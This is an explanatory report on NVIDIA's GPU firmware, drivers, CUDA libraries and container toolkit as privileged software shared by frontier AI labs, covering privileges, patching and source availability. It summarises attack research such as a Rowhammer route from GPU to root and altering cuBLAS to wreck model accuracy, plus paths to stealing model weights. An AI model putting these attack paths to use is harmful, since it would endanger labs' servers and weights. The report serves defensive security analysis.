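# NVIDIA's GPU Drivers, CUDA and Container Toolkit as a Privileged Dependency Shared by Frontier AI Labs

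## What do NVIDIA's driver, CUDA and container toolkit do on an AI server, and with what privilege?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs very many arithmetic operations at once. Companies train and run large AI models on servers that typically hold eight GPUs, and the American company NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs in those servers. NVIDIA's GPUs need its software to work: firmware on the chip, a driver in the operating system, the CUDA programming libraries, and tools that connect containers to the GPUs. Because so many servers run the same few releases, a fault in this software, or a deliberate change to it, can affect many organisations at the same time.

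Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are usually the most important thing to protect on an AI server, because anyone who copies them has the model. Some of NVIDIA's components control the whole machine and could therefore read the weights. Others have no more rights than an ordinary program but handle the weights as part of their normal work.

### Kernel, root, containers and direct memory access

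Processors run code in at least two modes. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode and can reach all memory and every device. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where each can access only its own memory and must ask the kernel for anything else through a system call. A kernel module is code that an administrator loads into the running kernel, which gives it the kernel's full control of the machine. The administrator account on Linux is called root. Root programs still run in user mode, but the kernel grants almost any request from them, normally including requests to load a module, so root can usually get code running in kernel mode.

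A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. According to the security firm Wiz, a low-level program called runc usually sets up a container by creating namespaces, which limit what the processes can see, and control groups, which limit what they can consume, and then starts the container's main program. All the containers on a server share the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the host.

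Where the NVIDIA driver runs therefore depends on the set-up. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* describes a design that puts each container inside a small virtual machine. A helper binds the server's GPUs to a generic Linux pass-through driver, and the NVIDIA driver runs inside the virtual machine. When several virtual machines share one GPU, NVIDIA's code also runs on the host. In Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, a guide to one Kubernetes-based cloud platform, the NVIDIA module on the host divides each L40S card into 16 virtual functions by default.

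Passing a large model through the CPU would be slow, so a GPU uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's main memory itself. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) confines each device to the memory pages that the kernel has mapped for it. However, the driver has to share some of its own working memory with the GPU, and the IOMMU lets the GPU write there.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used that opening. The attack gained control of a GPU's memory through Rowhammer, in which rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits in the next row. It then had the GPU overwrite data that the kernel driver uses without checking. This made the driver write outside its own buffers in the kernel, and the researchers got a root shell with the IOMMU on. They showed the attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off, and knew of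 no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on the stacked memory (HBM) of data-centre GPUs. In principle, anyone who gained the same control of the GPU by other means could also carry out the last step, from the GPU into the driver.

### The stack from the GPU upwards

Each recent NVIDIA GPU contains a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that runs closed, NVIDIA-signed firmware. It initialises and manages the GPU, work that the driver once did on the server's CPU. NVIDIA describes the core of its driver as running partly on the host CPU and partly on the GSP, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. The firmware files come with the driver, which uses them by default on every GPU from the Turing generation (2018) onwards, according to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* in NVIDIA's driver manual.

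The two halves exchange messages through queues in memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes this exchange for nouveau, a community-written Linux driver for NVIDIA cards that can use the same firmware. The driver puts a remote procedure call, a request with a function number and parameters, into a command queue. The GSP carries it out and writes the result to a status queue. One message can fill up to 16 memory pages, and the driver splits anything longer.

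Lin and colleagues call a party privileged on the GPU if it can do what the kernel driver can do, such as read any GPU memory or issue control commands. They count the GSP as privileged, along with the GPU's memory management unit, the circuit that translates a GPU program's addresses into physical locations. Malicious GSP firmware would have this power over every job on the card, and the server's operating system cannot easily inspect the processor it runs on.

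The NVIDIA kernel driver runs above the firmware and consists of five Linux modules, which NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules* lists. Two of them, nvidia-modeset and nvidia-drm, serve displays and graphics and matter little on an AI server. The main module, nvidia, controls the hardware. It allocates GPU memory, switches between jobs and, most importantly for security, builds the GPU's page tables, which determine the physical memory each program can reach. These tables isolate programs that share a GPU from one another. Once Lin and colleagues could rewrite them, they read other processes' data from GPU memory, including a language model's weights.

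NVIDIA describes nvidia-uvm, the unified memory module, as sharing memory between the CPU and the GPU. A program can use the same address for unified memory on both processors, and the module moves each page to whichever processor accesses it. Data goes to the GPU only on first use, and when GPU memory fills up, the module moves the least recently used pages back to main memory. Weights in unified memory can therefore be moved to the server's main memory without any explicit copy in the program. The fifth module, nvidia-peermem, supports direct transfers between GPU memory and network adapters.

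NVIDIA publishes the source code of these modules and supports Blackwell and later GPUs only with the published version. The firmware below them and the CUDA user-mode driver above them remain closed source. All the parts must come from the same release, as NVIDIA warned when it first opened the modules, so an administrator who updates the kernel driver normally also updates the firmware and user-mode driver.

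Loading this driver into the kernel can make a server less secure, as Google Cloud's *Configure secure kernel module loading* shows. In Google's managed Kubernetes service, ordinary servers and servers with Google's TPU chips run with LoadPin, a Linux protection that blocks kernel modules from outside the operating system image. On GPU servers, Google leaves LoadPin off by default so that NVIDIA's driver can load, and it calls that setting less secure. It also offers signature checks on modules to restore some of the lost control.

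A program does not normally call the kernel modules itself. It loads the CUDA user-mode driver, a closed library with the name libcuda, which turns requests such as "copy this array" or "run this function" into commands for the GPU. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced how it does so. At the start the library has the kernel driver map a region of the GPU's registers into the program's own memory. After that it can submit work without the kernel:

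1. It writes the commands into a buffer in memory.
2. It adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to a ring-shaped queue.
3. It advances the queue's index and writes an identifier to a "doorbell" register on the GPU.
4. The GPU fetches the new entry, reads the commands and passes them to its compute or copy engines.

Only operations that need operating-system privilege, such as mapping memory, go through the kernel driver. To observe GPU commands, Yan and colleagues had to modify the open kernel driver so that the processor paused the program at every write to the GPU's doorbell register. An unmodified server doesn't do this, so a security tool that monitors system calls can detect a job setting up its GPU memory but not the individual commands that follow.

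The CUDA Toolkit is a separate product that contains compilers, tools and mathematical libraries such as cuBLAS, which does the matrix arithmetic central to most AI models. NVIDIA versions the toolkit's components independently (NVIDIA, 2025). The libraries run inside the program that uses them, usually underneath a framework such as PyTorch, and part of their code runs on the GPU. Lin and colleagues changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS code in GPU memory and cut the accuracy of the models they tested from as high as 80% to zero. They did this by attacking the memory from outside, on the same workstation card, but someone who could alter the library before an organisation installed it would not need such an attack.

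Neither libcuda nor the CUDA Toolkit libraries need any special privilege to reach the weights, because they run in the process that holds them. Any code in a process can read that process's memory, and a library that multiplies weight matrices receives their addresses as arguments. File permissions, containers and user accounts separate one program from another, so they don't protect the weights from a library inside the same program. A malicious library could therefore steal the model if the process can send data out, which depends on network rules that NVIDIA's software does not set.

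### Components that run as root

A container does not have access to the host's GPUs or driver libraries on its own, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies both. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the older arrangement, in which a wrapper around runc adds a hook to the container's description and passes the description to runc. A hook is a program that the container runtime runs at a set point while a container starts. In this case, runc creates the container and runs the hook before starting the container's own program. The hook reads the container's configuration to determine which GPUs the container should get, then calls a command-line tool that places the device files, libraries and binaries in the container's file system.

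Wiz points out that the hook acts before runc has set up all the restrictions that will apply to the running container. It works from the host, on files that the container image may control. This combination is why flaws in hooks can be so serious.

The method has since changed. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the toolkit, from version 1.18.0 the toolkit's runtime by default generates a Container Device Interface (CDI) description when a container starts, instead of using the older hook. CDI is a standard way to declare which devices and files a container receives, and the container runtime then does most of the mounting. NVIDIA has deprecated the older mode but still supports it where users need it. CDI still uses small hooks for tasks such as creating links to libraries and refreshing the list that programs use to find them. Since version 1.17.7, the hook that refreshes the list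 has run in its own namespaces, which NVIDIA describes as a security improvement.

These hooks normally have root's rights on the host, and a known limitation shows that the design has relied on them. Kubernetes, which most large clusters use to place containers on servers, can run a container in its own user namespace, so that root inside the container is an unprivileged user outside it. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the GPU Operator, version 26.3.1 does not support this for containers that use GPUs, because the hook loses its usual rights and cannot read the configuration file it needs, so the container fails to start. NVIDIA's workaround is to leave user namespaces off. Toolkit version 1.20.1 fixes a related permission error, but only for crun, an alternative to runc.

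The GPU Operator is NVIDIA's Kubernetes software for installing and updating everything above on each server. NVIDIA's *gpu operator* repository explains that the Operator runs all its components, including the driver, as containers. Several of these containers have little isolation from the host. The driver and toolkit containers run in privileged mode and share the host's process list and inter-process communication. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* says they need this access to use the host's files and devices, restart system services, and load and unload kernel modules. Another component, which partitions GPUs, copies a program onto the host and runs it there.

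Kubernetes allocates GPUs to ordinary containers. Management containers, such as monitoring agents, can access all the GPUs without an allocation by setting an environment variable and choosing NVIDIA's runtime. NVIDIA recommends that only management containers do this, and it advises administrators to keep all other users out of the Operator's part of the cluster.

The stack also includes two services, Fabric Manager and Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). Fabric Manager configures the links between GPUs on servers that connect them through NVSwitch chips, such as NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX systems. DCGM collects health and usage figures, which DCGM Exporter publishes for a monitoring system to read over the network. From version 26.3.0 of the Operator, an administrator can have the exporter listen directly on the host's network, and version 26.3.1 extends this option to all the Operator's components.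 This helps in clusters with unusual networking, but it also lets any machine that can reach the host's addresses reach those services.

The table assumes ordinary containers on a server without virtual machines.

| Part | Where it runs | Privilege | Is the source open? | What an attacker who controlled it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP firmware | A small processor on the GPU | Full control of that GPU; DMA to main memory within the IOMMU's limits | No | All data in that GPU's memory, including weights; possibly the host, through the kernel driver |
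| NVIDIA kernel driver | The host's kernel | Kernel mode | Yes | Everything on the server |
| CUDA user-mode driver | Inside every process that uses the GPU | The same as that process | No | The weights, inputs, outputs and credentials in that process |
| CUDA Toolkit libraries | Inside the process; compilers run on build machines | The same as the process or the build job | Mostly not | The same data, and the correctness of the model's results |
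| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | On the host, while a container starts | Normally root | Yes | The host, and through it every container there |
| GPU Operator | Containers on each GPU server, and a controller in the cluster | Privileged containers that can load kernel modules | Yes, though it installs closed parts | Every GPU server that it manages |
| Fabric Manager and DCGM | Background services or containers on the host | Usually root | Fabric Manager no; DCGM in part | The host, the links between GPUs, and usage data |

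NVIDIA licenses the GPU Operator's source code under Apache 2.0 but distributes the ready-made images, which most administrators run, under its own product terms. The entry "Everything on the server" also includes anything that passes through the server while the attacker is there, such as storage keys or credentials for other machines.

### A job starts on an eight-GPU server

Suppose a cluster runs Kubernetes with the GPU Operator and current defaults, and a job needs all eight GPUs of one server to run a model.

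1. Before any job arrives, a privileged container from the GPU Operator loads the kernel modules. It acts as root, and the modules then run in kernel mode. The kernel driver starts each GPU and its GSP firmware. Fabric Manager sets up the links between the eight GPUs, and another Operator component, the device plugin, reports to Kubernetes that eight GPUs are free.

2. Kubernetes assigns the job to the server, and the device plugin matches it with the GPUs. The server fetches the container image, which holds the developers' code, a framework and the CUDA Toolkit libraries. The kernel driver stays on the host, and libcuda normally comes from the host as well, although an image can carry a newer compatible copy.

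3. The container runtime reads the CDI description and adds the eight GPUs' device files and the driver libraries to the container. The Container Toolkit's hooks then run with root's rights and prepare the links and the library list. When they finish, runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the job's program. The toolkit has no further part in the job.

4. The program loads libcuda, which has only the program's own rights. It opens the device files and makes system calls to the kernel driver. In kernel mode, with the GSP handling part of the work, the driver creates a context on each GPU and builds page tables that keep this program's memory apart from everyone else's.

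5. The program reads the weights from storage. If the files are encrypted, it obtains the key, decrypts them, usually in main memory, and calls CUDA to copy them to the GPUs, each of which commonly holds a share of the model. The user-mode driver writes the copy commands, and the GPUs fetch the data by DMA. From then on the weights normally sit unencrypted in GPU memory, because the GPU's arithmetic units work on the numbers themselves. Disk encryption has protected the drives and the backups, but it does not cover this copy. (Confidential computing, a hardware feature that shuts the host's operator out of a workload, narrows the set of parties who can read the copy. The GPU still has to work on plain numbers.)

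6. The job computes. The CUDA libraries supply the GPU code for the matrix arithmetic, and libcuda submits it through the doorbell, again with nothing more than the program's rights. The GPUs exchange partial results over the links that Fabric Manager configured. If the model spans several servers, the network adapters can read GPU memory directly, with the help of the nvidia-peermem module. DCGM reads usage figures throughout.

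7. The program exits, and the kernel driver closes its contexts and frees the GPU memory. The modules and the firmware stay loaded, and whatever they contain will be there when the next job brings its own weights.

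## Which frontier developers run this software, and where do they avoid it?

Nearly every developer of frontier models runs NVIDIA's driver on at least some of the servers that hold its weights, but some frontier clusters don't use it. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses Google's and Amazon's chips alongside NVIDIA's. Servers built around Google's or Amazon's chips don't need NVIDIA's kernel driver, libcuda or Container Toolkit.

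Google makes chips called tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon makes Trainium, and Microsoft has designed an accelerator called Maia. AMD sells GPUs that compete directly with NVIDIA's. Huawei makes the Ascend line, which matters most in China, where American export controls limit what NVIDIA can sell. The American company Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer. Each of these chips comes with its own driver and libraries.

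The table lists chips that developers have named in their own model cards, technical reports and announcements. The row for Anthropic also draws on press accounts of its share prospectus. Each entry applies only to the model and date beside it. DeepSeek, for instance, has released its V4 models since R1, and they may have been trained on different chips.

| Developer | Chips named, and for what | Date | Dependence on NVIDIA |
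|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | NVIDIA, to train Grok 4 | July 2025 | All NVIDIA |
| Mistral | NVIDIA H200, to train Mistral Large 3; Cerebras, for fast answers in its chat app | December 2025; February 2025 | All NVIDIA for training |
| DeepSeek | NVIDIA H800, to train R1 | September 2025 | All NVIDIA for that model's training |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA GB200, to train and serve GPT-5.3-Codex; Cerebras, to serve a smaller version | February 2026 | Mixed, mainly NVIDIA |
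| Meta | NVIDIA H100, to train Llama 4; AMD, on order | April 2025; February 2026 | Mixed, mainly NVIDIA |
| Microsoft | NVIDIA H100, to train MAI-1-preview; its own Maia 200, mainly to serve models | August 2025; January 2026 | Mixed |
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA, to train and serve Claude; AMD from 2027 | April and October 2026 | Mixed; split between chips not public |
| Google DeepMind | TPUs, to train Gemini 3 Pro; NVIDIA, to serve Gemini in some customers' data centres | November 2025; August 2025 | Mostly other chips |
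| Zhipu | Huawei Ascend, to train GLM-Image, an image generator | January 2026 | None for that model's training |
| Huawei | Ascend, to train Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | None for that model's training |

### From all NVIDIA to almost none

Few developers depend on NVIDIA for everything, although many have trained a leading model on its GPUs alone. The clearest case is xAI, which trained Grok 4 on Colossus, its Memphis cluster, when it had about 200,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, but it had already turned to Cerebras for one feature of its chat app. DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s for R1. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with slower links between GPUs.

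OpenAI and Meta have moved a little further toward other hardware. OpenAI trained and served its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex on NVIDIA systems, and a week later released a smaller version that runs on Cerebras hardware. It still called GPUs foundational to its training and serving. OpenAI and Meta have each signed agreements for several gigawatts of AMD GPUs, with the first deliveries due in the second half of 2026. These orders are weaker evidence of a move away from NVIDIA's software than a finished model on other hardware, because deliveries can slip and porting software takes time.

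Anthropic's position is the best documented. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and matches each job to the chips best suited to it. One of its largest training sites is built around Trainium2 chips instead of NVIDIA GPUs. Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* describes the site as a group of Amazon data centres with nearly half a million of these chips, which gave Anthropic more than five times the computing power behind its earlier models. In a statement that Anthropic published, Amazon's chief executive said that Anthropic had committed to run its models on Trainium for the next decade.

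The company filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) went through the contracts in it:

| Hardware | Suppliers | Contract value |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs | Broadcom, Google and other TPU providers | About $401–426 billion |
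| NVIDIA GPUs | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | About $251 billion |
| Trainium and other Amazon capacity | Amazon | At least $110 billion |
| AMD GPUs | AMD | Over $20 billion expected |

When the separate deals for TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs are added up, NVIDIA hardware accounts for a little under a third of the money and TPUs for about half. These shares are rough because some contract figures are minimum commitments, some are ceilings and one is an estimate. Amazon's figure also covers anything else Anthropic rents from it, possibly including NVIDIA GPUs. Dollars also can't be converted precisely into work done, because Anthropic gives no percentages by chip and no figures for power.

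Anthropic expects to have all the capacity from its largest NVIDIA contract, with SpaceXAI, in December 2026, when the contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month. Much of its TPU capacity comes online only in 2027 or later, so NVIDIA's share of Anthropic's computing could temporarily be well above a third. That share could fall again quickly, because Anthropic can drop the SpaceXAI capacity on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

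Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded or amended several agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October 2026 for access to NVIDIA GPUs. SpaceXAI also makes Grok, so two competing frontier developers rely on NVIDIA servers from the same operator.

Google DeepMind is the only leading American developer in the table that trains mostly without NVIDIA. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro names TPUs as the training hardware, and its earlier report on Gemini 2.5 describes pods of 8,960 TPUs spread over several data centres. Gemini's weights still reach NVIDIA servers, because since August 2025 Google has offered Gemini on NVIDIA GPUs in the version of its cloud that customers install in their own buildings.

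Chinese developers differ in how far they avoid NVIDIA. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Zhipu, better known for its GLM language models, trained GLM-Image entirely on Ascend hardware, but that is a much smaller job than training a frontier language model, so it is weak evidence about the rest of Zhipu's work. DeepSeek's R1 is still evidence that some Chinese developers use NVIDIA hardware.

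### What a mixed developer still shares

A developer that serves a model on several kinds of chip puts a full copy of the weights on each kind of server. If an attacker used a flaw in NVIDIA's kernel driver to copy a Claude model from a modest group of NVIDIA servers, they would have all of its weights without touching the TPU or Trainium clusters. It is not public which Claude models run on NVIDIA chips, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many this applies to.

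When NVIDIA publishes a fix for the driver or toolkit, Anthropic's NVIDIA servers need it on the same day as xAI's. Anthropic's TPU and Trainium servers don't need it, but they run privileged drivers from Google and Amazon that other customers of those chips also use. Linux, the container runtime and Kubernetes often run on all of these machines.

If a faulty driver release forced a developer with a mix of chips to switch off its NVIDIA servers for a week, its other clusters would keep working. Anthropic cites "greater resilience" as one benefit of its range of chips. How much work could move to the other clusters depends on their spare capacity and on whether the software already runs on their chips. Spare capacity looks scarce at Anthropic, whose prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes the company as "compute-constrained", with customer demand above what it can supply.

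### The dependence through clouds

Many frontier developers rent much of their hardware. OpenAI has contracts for NVIDIA capacity with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Google and Amazon design their own chips but also rent out NVIDIA's, so they have to maintain NVIDIA's software for their customers whatever their own models run on.

Clouds supply NVIDIA's code with rented servers mainly through machine images and managed Kubernetes. A machine image is a ready-made copy of an operating system from which a cloud starts a server. Wiz notes that many such images and AI platforms come with the Container Toolkit already installed. In managed Kubernetes, the cloud runs the cluster's control software and prepares the servers, and the GPU Operator installs the toolkit in many of these clusters. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the toolkit is the backbone of many managed AI and GPU services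 at all the major clouds. Not every managed service depends on it, because a cloud can connect containers to GPUs with its own software. Google's managed Kubernetes, for example, has its own driver installer and device plugin, and the GPU Operator is optional.

Who installs a fix depends on what the developer has rented:

- **Its own servers.** The developer tests and installs every driver release itself, as xAI does in Colossus.

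- **A rented virtual machine or whole physical server.** The cloud looks after the building, the hardware and, for a virtual machine, the hypervisor. The NVIDIA kernel driver normally runs in the customer's operating system, and the customer updates it. A new machine image from the cloud does nothing for servers that are already running. They keep the old driver until the customer upgrades or replaces them.

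- **Managed Kubernetes.** The cloud prepares the update, and the customer often controls when it reaches the servers. Amazon publishes new images with a newer driver and toolkit, but customers who use its standard managed groups of servers have to start the rollout themselves. Google and Microsoft can upgrade servers automatically, within maintenance windows that the customer sets. CoreWeave runs Kubernetes directly on physical servers and supplies the operating system image, driver included. Customers of the three big clouds can also decline the supplied driver and install their own through the GPU Operator, which makes the patching their job.

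- **A managed model service.** With a service such as Amazon Bedrock, the customer sends text and receives an answer. The cloud, or the model's developer behind it, patches everything, and the customer normally cannot find out which driver version handled the request.

A developer with several suppliers can be in more than one of these positions at once. Its clusters may get the same NVIDIA fix on different days, and another company may decide when. A faulty new release could also reach clusters at several clouds within the same few weeks, because all the clouds get the software from NVIDIA.

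NVIDIA may soon own one of the main places where developers get models, too. On 3 September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform that hosts over three million open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pledged that users will not need NVIDIA hardware. The purchase had not closed by late October. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that NVIDIA expects to complete it in the first half of 2027 and that the US Justice Department is asking how it would affect competition.

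### Wiz's 35% and 37%

People often use two percentages from Wiz as a proxy for how widespread this software is. Both come from its announcements of flaws that let a container take over its host. Wiz's September 2024 headline said "over 35% of cloud environments" without giving a method. *Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments* (Apostol, 2024) explains the number as the share of environments with a vulnerable version of the Container Toolkit, though its text puts the share at about 33%. The Hacker News (2025) reports Wiz's figure for the second flaw, announced in July 2025, as 37%.

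Each flaw affected every toolkit version before its fix, and Wiz announced each flaw within days of the fix, when few organisations could have updated. The percentages are therefore probably close to the share of cloud environments that had the toolkit installed. The difference between 35% and 37% does not show a trend, because the headline and text of Apostol's article differ by at least as much. An installed toolkit may also be unused, so Wiz advises readers to check where it is in use.

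The figures are very weak evidence about frontier labs. An "environment" is roughly one organisation's presence in the cloud, so a company with a single GPU counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. Wiz sells cloud security software and presumably counted what that software could detect. That would probably leave out a lab's own data centre, and might leave out a cluster that the lab rents whole from a specialist such as CoreWeave. Where a cluster's setup is known, it is also better evidence than an average across all kinds of business. A cluster that runs its jobs in containers on NVIDIA GPUs very likely has the toolkit, while a TPU cluster doesn't need it.

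## How much of the driver can outsiders inspect since its kernel modules were opened?

Outsiders can read, change and rebuild NVIDIA's Linux kernel modules, but not the GSP firmware, libcuda or most of the CUDA libraries. Before 2022 the modules were closed too, so a company running CUDA on Linux had to load kernel code that it mostly could not read.

### How the open modules became the default

NVIDIA first published the kernel modules' source code in May 2022, with driver release R515, under two licences. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source, while the MIT licence allows almost any use, including private changes. NVIDIA called the code ready for production on Turing and Ampere data-centre cards, but only alpha quality on gaming and workstation cards, whose owners had to enable it with a special setting.

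NVIDIA said that publishing the modules' source code would let developers follow the driver's code while debugging and make it easier for Linux distributors such as Canonical and SUSE to package and sign the modules. It also expected reviews by outside users to improve the driver's quality and security.

The closed modules remained the default until 2024. In July of that year, Armstrong (2024) announced in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that the upcoming R560 release would install the open ones by default. He wrote that the open modules now performed as well as the closed ones or better, and supported newer features such as confidential computing.

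An NVIDIA employee gave a plainer explanation in the company's forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, saying that the change of default "was largely about testing". NVIDIA had been running its full test plans on the closed modules, on the closed modules with work offloaded to the GSP, and on the open modules, which was expensive. It wanted to concentrate its testing on the open modules, so it made sense to steer users to the version with the most testing. This gives labs a reason to prefer the open modules even if nobody there reads the source.

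Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open modules, so labs with the newest hardware can no longer choose the closed ones. The GB200 systems on which OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex use Blackwell GPUs and therefore need the open modules. An ordinary H100 server can still run the closed modules, although NVIDIA recommends the open ones there too. According to NVIDIA's notes for the R595 driver, some features, including confidential computing and direct transfers between storage and GPU memory, also work only with the open modules. Linux reserves some of its internal functions for modules with a GPL-compatible licence, which probably explains some of these restrictions.

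### What moved into the firmware

NVIDIA could open its kernel code partly because it had moved so much out of it. Dave Airlie, a Red Hat engineer who works on Linux graphics, wrote in his 2022 slides, *nouveau*, that NVIDIA "moved 'secrets' to GSP". The remaining kernel code was no longer secret, so NVIDIA could release it. He also noted that most of the proprietary functionality now ran on the GSP.

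Readers of the published source can trace work the firmware now does, such as starting up the GPU, only as far as the message queue between the kernel driver and the GSP. They can see which function the driver requests and with what parameters, but not how the firmware carries it out.

The move into firmware is also why the open modules don't support older GPUs. According to NVIDIA's notes for the R550 driver, the open modules depend on the GSP, which first appeared in the Turing generation. The closed modules can run without the firmware on at least some GPUs, using a setting described in NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. Owners of those GPUs can therefore avoid the closed firmware only by loading closed kernel modules, and Blackwell owners can't avoid it at all.

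Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor Airlie's slides give a figure for how much code moved into the firmware. The closest public figure is the size of the firmware files. Phoronix put the GSP firmware for the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series at 62 MB, compared with 80 MB for all of AMD's GPU firmware, which covers models from a decade old up to its Instinct data-centre accelerators. File size is a poor measure of how much logic is hidden, because the files can contain data as well as code and different GPU generations have separate files. AMD's GPUs also rely on closed firmware, so a lab would not avoid it by switching to AMD.

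The kernel modules still build the GPU's page tables, so their source is worth reading. The table compares what a lab can do with each part of the stack.

| Part | Can a lab read the source? | Can it run its own version? | What can it observe anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA kernel driver | Yes | Yes, if the version matches the other parts | Everything, by adding its own logging |
| GSP firmware | No | No, the GPU requires NVIDIA's signature | Its messages with the kernel driver |
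| CUDA user-mode driver | No | Not in practice | Its system calls and, with a modified kernel driver, its GPU commands |
| CUDA Toolkit libraries | Mostly not | It can write replacements for individual functions | Their results and the commands they cause |

A skilled engineer can also disassemble closed code, translating its machine instructions into a form people can read. This takes far longer than reading source code, and the engineer would have to repeat much of it for every release.

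### Building, patching and signing the modules

A lab can compile the driver's kernel modules itself instead of running the ones NVIDIA compiled. According to NVIDIA's R595 notes, the administrator removes any existing driver, installs everything except the kernel modules from NVIDIA's package, then downloads the modules' source code for the same version, compiles it and installs the result.

The lab can then sign the modules with its own key. Linux can be set to refuse any kernel module not signed with a key the machine trusts, and a lab that controls its servers can add its own key to the trusted list. Much smaller organisations can do this too. *Testers wanted for pre-built NVIDIA kernel modules*, by a volunteer Fedora packager, describes a system that rebuilds NVIDIA's open modules whenever Fedora's maintainers submit a new kernel for testing. It signs them with keys held in an Amazon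 service from which nobody can extract them. He built it because administrators commonly compile modules on the machine that will use them, which he considers unreliable. Building centrally also improves security, because the GPU servers don't need a compiler and an attacker has one well-guarded build system to target instead of thousands of servers.

A lab with the right engineers can also write and deploy its own fix for a reported flaw in the kernel driver before NVIDIA's release is ready. It can harden the code too. *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module Source*, solbjorn's modified copy of an early version, reworks the build so that the modules use the kernel's own protections, including one that makes some attacks harder by randomising the layout of data structures. The original version would not build and run properly on solbjorn's customised kernel, so private changes like these can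 take real effort.

NVIDIA publishes a snapshot of the source with each release, so a lab that patches the modules has to reapply its changes every time. The lab can submit its patches to NVIDIA, which reviews outside contributions and may include them, possibly altered, in a later release. NVIDIA warned in 2022 that these contributions might not appear as separate entries in the public change history.

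Outsiders can still compare snapshots to see what has changed. Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, published a comparison of its source packages for releases 535.247.01 and 535.261.03, dated March and June 2025. The newer release changed 57 files, adding 632 lines and removing 278. One engineer could read that before an update, but would have to work out the purpose of each change alone. The comparison also leaves out NVIDIA's changes to the firmware and libcuda in the same release.

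### Does the published source match what NVIDIA ships?

Most administrators install modules that NVIDIA has already compiled. The published source is useful to them only if it matches those modules, and outsiders can't easily check that it does.

The usual method is a reproducible build. If two people compile the same source with the same tools and get identical files, each has good evidence that nobody tampered with the other's build system. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds*, the kernel's ordinary build process can produce files that differ, for example because it writes the time of compilation into some of them. Such differences have to be removed before the builds can match.

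NVIDIA's code presents further obstacles to checking that the compiled modules match the published source. In the notes to an earlier source release, NVIDIA explained that the open modules share a code base with its proprietary drivers, and that it processes this shared code to produce the published source. It also said that users could compile the modules with any reasonably modern version of two common compilers. That is enough to build a working module, but building an identical file normally requires the compiler version and settings that NVIDIA used. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated that NVIDIA's compiled open modules match its published source. Few suppliers of compiled kernel modules could offer such proof, so its absence is not a sign of tampering.

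A lab that compiles the modules itself largely avoids the problem, because the code in its kernel comes from source it holds, whatever happened on NVIDIA's build servers. This matters most for deliberate subversion, since an attacker who broke into NVIDIA's build system could alter the compiled modules without changing the public source. The lab still has to trust its own compiler and build machines.

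### Why a lab cannot replace the firmware

The same approach fails for the GSP firmware because there is no source to compile and the GPU checks who made the firmware.

These checks began around 2014. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images* reported that some functions on the newest GPUs then on sale worked only if the hardware detected firmware signed by NVIDIA. Airlie dates the change to the second version of the Maxwell generation. He wrote that it brought complicated start-up procedures that only NVIDIA could really debug.

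The signature makes it harder for an attacker to hide malicious code on a GPU. Someone who gains root on a server can replace almost any software there, but can't simply install altered GSP firmware that would survive reinstalling the operating system.

The signature check also stops the lab, like an attacker, from changing the firmware. The lab can't remove functions it never uses, and if researchers find a flaw, it has to wait for NVIDIA to fix it and then install a whole matching driver release. A valid signature proves only that the firmware came from someone who holds NVIDIA's key. It doesn't show that the code is free of flaws, and it wouldn't expose a malicious change that NVIDIA had signed.

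### What researchers have done with the source

The open modules have helped researchers study the parts of the driver that are still closed. Yan and colleagues could pause a program at each write to the doorbell register because libcuda has to request access to that register from the kernel driver. They altered the published code that handles the request, then used the layouts in NVIDIA's public header files to decode the commands that libcuda wrote.

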